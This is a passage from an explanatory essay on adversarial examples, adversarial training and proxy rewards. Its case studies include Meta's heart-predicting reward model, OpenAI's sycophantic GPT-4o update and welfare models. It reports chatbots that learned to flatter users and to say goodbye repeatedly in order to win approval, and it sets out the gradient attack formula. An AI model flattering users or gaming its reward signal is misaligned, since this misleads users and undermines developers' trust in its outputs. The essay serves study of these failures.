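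This is a boundary error, and a wide range of training data did not prevent it. An optimizer selecting images by CLIP's score would choose the noise over every ordinary photograph of a cat. The experiment does not quite establish Soares's claim, because the search began with noise and stopped once the score was high enough. It shows that bad images with very high scores are easy to find, but not what the highest-scoring image looks like.

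### How gradients find the errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has constructed so that a model misjudges it in a way people would not. The best-known kind starts from an ordinary picture and changes it so slightly that people notice nothing. The method uses the same mathematics as training. To train a network, developers calculate how the loss, the penalty for wrong answers, would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights. This set of responses is the gradient, and they adjust the weights to make the loss smaller. An attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates how the loss responds to each pixel instead. The simplest attack then moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction makes the loss larger:

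x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

Tiny adversarial changes add up because they all push the score in the same direction. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a color image 224 pixels on a side, and every weight is 0.001 in size. Moving each value by 1% of the brightness range in the worst direction changes the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.004. A network can therefore be robust to random noise but fail on a much fainter pattern that an attacker has chosen.

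Stronger attacks take many small steps and, after each one, pull the image back within a fixed distance of the original. Researchers measure that distance in two main ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a few large changes or many small ones.

### Hidden features and high dimensions

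An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, which may even give it the same wrong label. If these errors were unrelated accidents of each network's training, they would not coincide like this.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks use patterns that predict the right label but that people don't notice. In Davis's illustration of their main experiment, researchers imperceptibly alter photographs of birds until a network classifies them as bicycles, then label them "bicycle". They do the reverse with photographs of bicycles. Every label in this collection looks wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures does well on normal photographs of birds and bicycles, so the imperceptible changes must carry information about the two classes.

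This problem is harder to fix than the one in the tank story. Photographs taken on another day would break the link between weather and tanks, but these hidden patterns remain predictive in new ordinary pictures, so training on more such pictures would not teach the network to stop using them.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. They trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, one network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A deliberate search still found mistakes at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

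They proved that any classifier with some errors on the inner sphere must have them close to most points. If its accuracy there is p and there are n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For one error in ten million it gives 5.2/22.4, or about 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance.

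The theorem doesn't make errors inevitable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always a stretched sphere, described by 500 numbers. With 50 million training points, all 500 were in the correct range and no adversarial examples remained. With one million, 325 of the numbers were wrong, but the mistakes canceled out on typical points and the network again made no errors in 20 million tests. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that learns from a modest amount of data and classifies the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack.

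Geometry also constrains errors less for real pictures than for spheres. For handwritten digits, Gilmer's team constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average ℓ2 distance of about 6.6. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, closer than geometry required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

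If the errors are rare leftovers, more data and a better-suited model should remove them. But if they come from patterns that predict ordinary labels well, developers would need training examples in which those patterns predict the wrong label.

### Training on the attacks

Adversarial training supplies such examples by searching for a model's mistakes and training the model on them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the idea as a contest:

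minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, and S for the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The attacker looks for the allowed change that does the most harm, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that harm.

They first tried this on handwritten digits, letting the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the simple one-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on normal digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Network size mattered a great deal, and small networks trained against strong attacks ended up giving the same answer for every picture.

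They then attacked the trained network with changes of ℓ2 size 4, where the largest possible difference between two of these images is 28. Changes of size 4 began to alter the digits themselves. Davis points out a 9 that loses part of its loop and becomes a 7 or a 4, and an 8 that loses part of its left side and becomes a 3. Mądry and colleagues noted that such changes could mislead people too. If the only way to fool a recognizer is to change what a picture shows, its category is close to ours.

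Schott, Rauber and colleagues soon found stronger attacks on the same network. Their 2018 paper, *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, used several methods, including some that need no gradients. Some ℓ2 changes that fooled the network were as small as those that fool an undefended one, and most of these made little sense to people. The team also easily found unrecognizable images that the network classified as digits with high certainty. Rounding every pixel to black or white gave almost as much protection as adversarial training. Mądry's team had already found that their network's first layer applied simple brightness cut-offs, so part of what it had learned was a trick suited to the attacks it trained on.

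Schott and colleagues proposed using generators as a detector. They trained one generator for each handwritten digit, then classified an image by which generator reproduced it best. If none reproduced it well, the system spread its confidence evenly over all ten digits instead of picking one. Most of the changes that fooled the system made a digit look more like another digit to people. A detector built this way has some measure of how unusual an input is, which an ordinary detector lacks, but they showed this only for digits.

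The most striking evidence for adversarial training comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). They trained networks on photographs to resist attacks of up to ℓ2 size 3, then used the networks to design changes of up to size 30 and tested these on people. Random changes of that size don't affect what people see. The photographs had 150,528 pixel values, so two could be at most about 388 apart and were typically about 130 apart. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine kinds of animal.

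| Source of a change of ℓ2 size 30 | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Very little |
| Adversarially trained network, aiming away from the original animal | About 90% no longer reported the original animal |
| Adversarially trained network, aiming at a chosen animal | 60% reported the chosen animal, against 11% by chance |

Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. People needed about twice as large a change as the networks did. Even so, attacks on these networks also worked on people, which would be unlikely if the networks' categories had nothing in common with ours.

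*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) offers a more direct answer to Soares. It showed that maximizing the class score of an adversarially trained classifier produced realistic pictures without a separate generator. However, the starting point matters. When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure noise, the results for some animals were often unconvincing, although people still picked the intended animal 70% of the time when choosing from nine.

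### Can more capacity remove the squiggles?

In 2018 Yudkowsky described the robustness of machine learning as one of his two critical disagreements with Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the usual training method, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learned, meaning inputs that look normal by the standards of the training data but get the wrong answer. He did not expect that, by the time people were building general AI, anyone would have a competitive method that left no squiggles a powerful intelligence could find. He thought more computing power alone would not remove them, but he would gladly have seen $1 billion go to Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on the problem, if Goodfellow could use it.

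Christiano replied that classifying every slightly altered image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with a large enough network and enough data. The failure of Mądry's smaller networks fits this prediction. Davis thought in 2024 that the experiment on human perception also favored Christiano, although it was too early to be sure.

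Mądry's team also tested small color photographs of animals and vehicles, letting the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Their network classified 45.8% correctly under attack. A 2023 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined reached 71.07% against a stronger set of attacks with the same pixel limit. That is progress, but people would classify nearly all of these pictures correctly. As of March 2026, Salvatore's team still considered networks far less robust than human vision.

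Salvatore's team compared 18 networks and estimated how many independent directions the images in each class can vary in. Real photographs of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20 directions, while the images that an ordinary network confidently puts in a class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. The figure was lower for more robust networks, but still around 250 for the most robust. When the search began from noise, the 2023 network produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, but most of its other classes still gave something like noise. The team attributes adversarial examples to the excess directions. A correlation can't establish that, and a search that starts from noise and barely has to move will return very varied images anyway.

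Christiano can still say that nobody has used enough capacity or data. A commenter on Davis's essay pointed to a vision model with about 22 billion parameters, far more than most image classifiers have. When an object's shape and texture suggest different answers, this model goes by shape 87% of the time, which is closer to the human rate of 96% than any earlier model came. The commenter said that adversarial examples certainly still exist for such models but look less weird to people. Greater scale appears to make a model's errors more like human ones, but not to remove them.

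### Attackers without limits and outcomes without labels

Another commenter on Davis's essay argued that even complete success with images would leave a gap. Adversarial training needs a description of what the attacker may do. Mądry's attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3, whereas a superintelligence optimizing the world could rearrange almost anything. A search limited to slight alterations of real photographs would never have found the noise that scored 0.6 on CLIP.

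Adversarial training also needs correct labels. With images, developers assume that any image close enough to a photograph of a dog also shows a dog, so they can label millions of attacks automatically. They have no such rule for possible futures. A small physical difference can separate a sleeping person from a dead one, and two futures that differ in almost every physical detail may be equally good. The same kind of search for attacks also works against models that score text, where changing a single word can reverse the meaning.

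Developers could instead ask people to judge the strange outcomes that the search finds. The commenter expected this to be slow and expensive, because current models need many examples, and also worried that human judgement has adversarial examples too. The people who reported the wrong animal in Gaziv's experiment are evidence that it does. Even a welfare model that matched human verdicts exactly would then still have the target error that Habryka described.

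## Heart reactions at Meta and thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI

Nobody can label good conversations automatically, but some chatbot users press a button when a reply pleases them. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI described chatbots they had trained on this feedback. Few deployed systems come closer to Hibbard's 2001 design, though they use hearts and thumbs-up ratings instead of smiles.

### Predicting a heart

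People who use Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a message to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict which messages would get one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of a new user's first-day messages that got a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings went with 5% higher odds. Hearts were therefore a proxy for continued use, which was itself a proxy for satisfaction, and people can keep using a chatbot without being better off.

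Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so Han and colleagues oversampled hearts to make up 10% of their one million examples. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of a conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and a label, which was 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it didn't. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to estimate the probability that a single reply would get a heart. Nearly all messages go without a heart, including replies that delighted someone who never uses the heart button, so a label of 0 doesn't mean the user was displeased.

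P[Love] predicted hearts well on ordinary replies. Given one random message with a heart and one without, it scored the message with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The researchers also computed its average score for each of ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with how much each version had changed the rate of hearts in live tests, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so this correlation describes P[Love] before anyone optimized against it.

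Even then, P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely reward a chatbot for turning them down. Filtering the training data hardly helped with refusals, so the team relied on a separate safety score.

### Three versions of one chatbot

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger model, Llama 3 70B. The training reward for all three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward model and 0.3 to a safety reward model, both of which learned from expert annotators' comparisons. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta trained each version to write replies more like the highest-scoring of four samples, with a KL penalty. It then randomly assigned live users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

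| Result | P[Love] weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from live users | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The chatbots trained on hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their replies were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one case, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with weight 0.3 said goodbye each time.

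Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. The differences in score, 0.07 and 0.25, are more informative. If they are raw scores from the usual comparison formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. That is a real loss, but the chatbot was still usable.

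### Where the goodbyes came from

People often give a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. P[Love] had therefore learned a real pattern, but people were probably giving the heart for the pleasant conversation that came before the goodbye.

Reward models are usually trained on people's comparisons of two replies to the same message, which partly guards against this mistake because both replies follow the same conversation. P[Love] learned from hearts in separate conversations, so a reply could be credited for what came before it. Han and colleagues tested this risk on a public dataset of comparisons. They randomly discarded one reply from each pair, labelled the other by whether annotators had preferred it, and trained a reward model on those labels. It was only 3% less accurate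 than one trained on complete pairs. But the annotators had been judging the replies themselves, so the test could not reveal a habit of rewarding whichever message came last.

The goodbyes can't have produced many of the extra hearts. In a million messages, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts and the version with weight 0.3 about 1,280, while the number of messages containing "bye" would rise from 7,200 to 28,000. Even if each of those 20,800 extra goodbyes doubled the chance of a heart, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, together they would add only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. The rest probably came from the warmer tone.

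Another Meta team found that a reward model may not be the only source of such habits. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team attributed this to the chatbot's tendency to copy the style of earlier turns. The same tendency might explain why the chatbot in the gibberish conversation kept saying goodbye after the first time.

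### Real hearts for worse replies

Most of what went wrong with P[Love] was target error. Its average score rose by about 18% for the version with weight 0.1 and 33% for the version with weight 0.3. Live hearts rose somewhat less, by 9.7% and 28%, but the predicted rises fall within the 95% confidence intervals, which run from about 1% to 19% and from 19% to 37%. Users gave more hearts to chatbots that were less helpful by the annotators' standard, so even a perfect predictor of hearts would have rewarded the same change.

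The repeated goodbyes look more like boundary error. Probably few people would give a heart to the fourth goodbye in a row, but P[Love] had learned to associate goodbyes with hearts and had probably been trained on few conversations like this one. Han and colleagues didn't publish the rate of hearts for these messages, so this classification is a judgement.

These changes required only mild optimization. One round of best-of-4 shifts a model's output distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats. It can make any kind of reply at most four times as common, which could raise "bye" from 0.72% of messages to at most 2.9%. The version with weight 0.3 reached 2.8%, so a single round could have produced the whole increase if the scoring had favored a goodbye whenever one was available.

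But Meta repeated the rounds over roughly 10,000 training steps, and their effects accumulate. If a model has perfectly learned to write best-of-4 replies, choosing the best of four of its replies is equivalent to best-of-16. Five perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024, a KL divergence of up to 5.9 nats. The KL penalty and the other two reward models limited how much the chatbot changed, so the actual optimization was probably much weaker than thousands of perfect rounds would suggest. Han and colleagues did not report the total divergence.

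As a remedy, they suggested rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the helpfulness score was also high, so that a goodbye could earn reward at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. They tested only the simpler approach of reducing P[Love]'s weight. At a weight of 0.1 they saw no repeated goodbyes, although the word was still nearly three times as common as in the baseline.

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up ratings and other user behavior, but concluded that such models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They also tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on their ratings scored long answers above questions. This resembles the drop in follow-up questions in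 the study of hearts. The team used predictions of thumbs-up ratings and of whether a user would continue the conversation only to help choose examples for further training.

Their main reward model, which learned from annotators' choices, also failed once. On prompts from real users, it scored replies from the chatbot's twelfth version higher than replies from the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal prompts, the figure was 43.7%. In a live test, the team's measure of depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. This was overoptimization. It looks more like boundary error than the extra hearts do, because people did not respond as the high scores implied. Nie and colleagues afterwards treated any figure above 65% as a warning. That limit helps against overfitting, but engagement can still be the wrong target.

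### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered its users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. This kind of excessive agreement and praise is usually called "sycophancy".

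OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, and their relative weights affect the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this signal and several other changes, including changes to how ChatGPT used memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI called the later explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes. The update clearly made ChatGPT more flattering, but how much the ratings contributed is less clear.

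The tests before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, general chat and personality, and a small number of users tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

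The trial with users was poorly suited to exposing this problem. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the training had taught the chatbot to win approval at the expense of honesty, the change would have looked like an improvement because the trial measured approval.

Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become obsequious, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported. OpenAI spent two days monitoring feedback and its own data, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

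This was target error, because a thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, and people sometimes like being agreed with when they are wrong. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the training had found strange replies that the reward signal misread. Many people who would welcome an agreeable answer to one question still objected to a chatbot that agreed with everything.

### Why people caught both failures

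Neither failure did much visible damage at Meta's or OpenAI's scale, although bad advice from ChatGPT could have seriously harmed someone in a crisis. In both cases, people noticed the problem by reading the replies. Han and colleagues found the unnecessary goodbyes when they compared the three versions by hand, a method they said would not scale. If they had chosen a version by its P[Love] score or its live heart reactions, they would have picked the one with the most goodbyes.

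The damage was also fairly easy to reverse. The chatbots could earn approval only by writing text, and they could not press the buttons themselves or prevent their developers from restoring an older model. This supports Hibbard's later case for continual relearning, at least while people control the training.

The two cases are much weaker evidence about a powerful optimizer. Yudkowsky also expected a weak machine to seem to work, so he and Hibbard would both have predicted mild, correctable failures from systems like these. The cases do show that under modest optimization, a recognizer that predicts ordinary reactions very accurately can still reward behavior that people reject.

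These cases are also a biased sample, because they are failures that annoyed people. A chatbot that made its users feel understood while giving them slightly worse advice might get good ratings and few complaints, and perhaps nobody would ever write a report about it.

### Changes at OpenAI after April 2025

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when users liked the model in trials. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate reaction, but it is still a form of approval.

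OpenAI later trained GPT-5 directly against flattery, scoring replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The live results are better evidence because the fixed test resembled the training. But they also depend on the grading, and a chatbot could learn forms of flattery that the graders miss.

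OpenAI also started to measure a harm that users' ratings are unlikely to reveal. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. By August 2026 the company was running these tests as long conversations with simulated users designed to provoke bad replies. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with the company's policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI considered the two comparable and saw no increase in bad replies in its live tests. The document has no section on sycophancy, and so no newer figure to compare with GPT-5's.

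### Do people really prefer flattery?

The simplest explanation of flattery is that people reward it and training amplifies what they reward. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people reward it, using three datasets of human choices between chatbot replies. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a check on 299 examples, the model's grades matched the majority human label 92% of the time.

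People's preference for agreement was weak. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built with annotators from five countries to study differences in values. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that human feedback doesn't simply teach models to flatter.

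One of their results points the other way. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, compared with 14.2 points when they made valid factual claims. When the same kinds of invalid claims came up in Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. Chatbot Arena's voters are more like the people who press ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, so the overall averages may understate the problem for ratings of that kind. The difference between the two datasets also suggests that developers can reduce this target error by changing whom they ask and how.

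A weak preference can also have a large effect once developers optimize for it. Among the HH-RLHF pairs that differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time. In the standard comparison formula, that is a score difference of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. Fully optimizing for that score with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^3.55, or about 35. This calculation assumes that the two replies are otherwise equal and that agreement itself earned the higher score, which the data can't establish. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these human choices.

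The researchers did train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on grades from a language-model judge. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views, and its criteria for social harmony favored avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained the small model for 1,000 steps on each set of criteria and on criteria that favored the opposite of each value.

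After training, the models rewarded for the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models rewarded for their opposites. The gap was 0.3 points at step 10 and widened at every later checkpoint. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, and 20 random values had effects in both directions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. But it shows that target error can occur despite a language model's broad knowledge of human concepts. Claude Opus could presumably distinguish support from agreement, but it wrote criteria that conflated them.

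### Flattery in 2026 models

Flattery has declined in some models but has not disappeared. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports ratings of conversations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on 30 tasks. On average, the chatbots' replies scored on the agreeing and flattering side of neutral. These averages pool the two models, so they don't show how much GPT-5.2 had improved on GPT-4o.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly 3,300 messages written to invite undeserved agreement. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The messages were artificial and deliberately difficult, so everyday rates are likely to be lower, but the lowest rate shows that developers can almost eliminate the behavior on a test like this.

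Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user made all 14 models more likely to agree inappropriately, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had almost no effect. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory of a user sometimes made flattery worse. Many assistants now store such profiles, which could also help them serve users' interests.

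*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) found that models overpraised people far more often in social and interpretive conversations than in objective reasoning. It measured whether praise was out of proportion to the quality of a user's contribution and the ability expected of that user. Meta's extra hearts also came mostly from emotional conversations, where neither the user nor the developer can easily check whether a pleasing reply was a good one.

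## Models that estimate how people feel

Welfare models are meant to estimate how people feel or how satisfied they are with their lives, whereas hearts and thumbs-up ratings record whether people liked a reply. Researchers built most welfare models for measurement and checked them against people's own reports. A few have since been used as rewards, which is a much harder test than matching those reports.

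### Learning from viewers' faces

One early experiment came close to Hibbard's original design. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018) used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a network that draws simple pictures of animals and objects. They argued, much as Hibbard had, that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against human interests.

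A webcam recorded people as they looked at sketches, and a network scored their faces for expressions such as amusement, contentment, sadness and concentration. In a pilot with seven people and 30 sketches, quality ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with contentment and −0.58 with concentration, which people show by frowning. The researchers then collected reactions from 28 people to 334 sketches. Sketch RNN draws each sketch from a list of 128 numbers, so they trained a second network to predict the facial reaction from those numbers and a third to change the numbers in ways that improved the predicted reaction.

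The new sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness in a double-blind test. When 79 people compared pairs of sketches, they chose the new version over the original about 62% of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770). The new rhinoceroses looked more like the real animal, and the new cats had larger, smiling faces.

Individual smiles were a poor measure of a sketch's quality. People smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures, or at their own faces on the screen, and one person beamed at a scribble. This is target error, but it did little harm because the third network could only choose among sketches. It couldn't show people their own faces more often, which might have been an easier way to get smiles.

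### Ranking scenarios and videos by pleasantness

Later welfare models learned from what people said about their feelings. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of tests of moral judgement. In its utilitarian part, a model gives each short scenario a score, U, for how pleasant it would be for the person in it. Scenarios that people rank higher should get a higher U. The paper suggested that U could also serve as a utility function for an AI to optimize.

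The utilitarian part has about 23,000 pairs of scenarios. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024) lists 14,000 for training, 5,000 for an ordinary test and 4,000 for a harder one. The designers used adversarial filtration, which makes a test harder by removing items that models easily get right. The test still contains only scenarios that people wrote, rather than ones an optimizer found. The annotators ranked scenarios from the viewpoint of a typical American, and a single pleasantness number can miss long-term effects.

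Comparisons are a good way to train models to judge how people feel. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found that models trained to predict preferences did significantly better on the pleasantness rankings than models trained to imitate good answers, but the two methods did about equally well on yes-or-no moral questions.

Mazeika, Tang and colleagues extended the approach to video in *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022). They collected viewers' reports of 27 emotions for 61,046 silent clips, each about 14 seconds long. They also collected comparisons of how pleasant the clips were, for 26,670 of them. Nine people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight agreed. They trained their models with the same formula developers use for reward models.

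The best model picked the more pleasant of two clips 86.7% of the time, compared with 63.4% without earlier training on recognizing actions in videos and 50% for guessing. The best model put three or four clips in the right order 44.6% of the time. If the comparisons within those lists had been as easy as the average pair, it would have got 13.3% of them wrong. At least 60% of the lists would then have been correct, even if each needed three comparisons, so the comparisons within lists must have been harder for it. An optimizer has a similar task because it has to find the best of many options, some of them very close.

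Mazeika and colleagues also tested how well the viewers' reported emotions predicted the rankings. Joy alone predicted them correctly 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while all 27 emotions together did so 89.6% of the time. The team had deliberately paired many clips that evoked similar emotions, so joy would probably be a better predictor on random pairs. Still, the result supports Hibbard's warning against reducing a machine's values to a single number, at least if that number measures only one kind of happiness.

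### Predicting life satisfaction

A good life involves much more than a pleasant 14 seconds. A closer measure comes from surveys in which people rate their satisfaction with their lives as a whole, usually from 1 to 10. Researchers can then give a language model a person's other survey answers, such as those about income, health and marriage, and ask it to predict the rating.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models could predict the satisfaction ratings of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, depending on the model, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression fitted to other respondents' answers. The language models made their largest errors on people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below, and they were less accurate in poorer countries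 with less internet access.

The models gave too little weight to people's sense of freedom and too much to unemployment and poor health, and most also gave too much weight to education. After adjusting for individual circumstances, average satisfaction in the surveyed countries ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of it. The models did not predict the unusually high satisfaction of people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru.

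Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on similarities in wording. To test this, they gave the models fabricated research in which, for instance, hearing unicorn voices went with high satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion with low satisfaction, or the reverse. They then asked about five situations whose descriptions fell between the two. The predictions of three models changed smoothly with the wording, while Claude's barely moved. The experiment shows that a few false documents can change what a welfare model rewards. It does not establish the team's conclusion that the models lacked conceptual understanding, because there is no fact about unicorn voices to get wrong, and guessing from the nearest example is reasonable.

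Stronger models still make these errors. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, predict the satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries. All six correctly predicted that satisfaction rises with income and varies more among poorer people. But within income groups, their predictions varied 24% to 60% less than people's answers did, and the models often misjudged how common very low and very high satisfaction were.

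Some of this narrowing is unavoidable. A questionnaire leaves out much of what makes one person happier than another, so a best guess should vary less than the truth. Powdthavee found that regression narrowed the range too. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) similarly argues that accurately predicting individuals' answers to psychological questionnaires would require richer information than the eleven facts the models were given about each person. In most product lines, the newest language model did worse than its predecessor, and a statistical model of real answers matched the best of 47 language models.

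Overall accuracy can hide these failures. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports in its abstract that its model classified people's satisfaction with 93.8% accuracy. The model scored only 73% on a measure that weights every class equally, regardless of size, so it must have been much worse on the rarer class.

If a model with a narrowed scale were used as a reward, it would undervalue help for the least satisfied people. Suppose it rates someone at 5 whose true satisfaction is 2. Raising that person to 6 is a gain of four points, but the model would record only one. The model would miss some of the person's misery, which is the opposite of the smiley-face error of counting happiness that doesn't exist.

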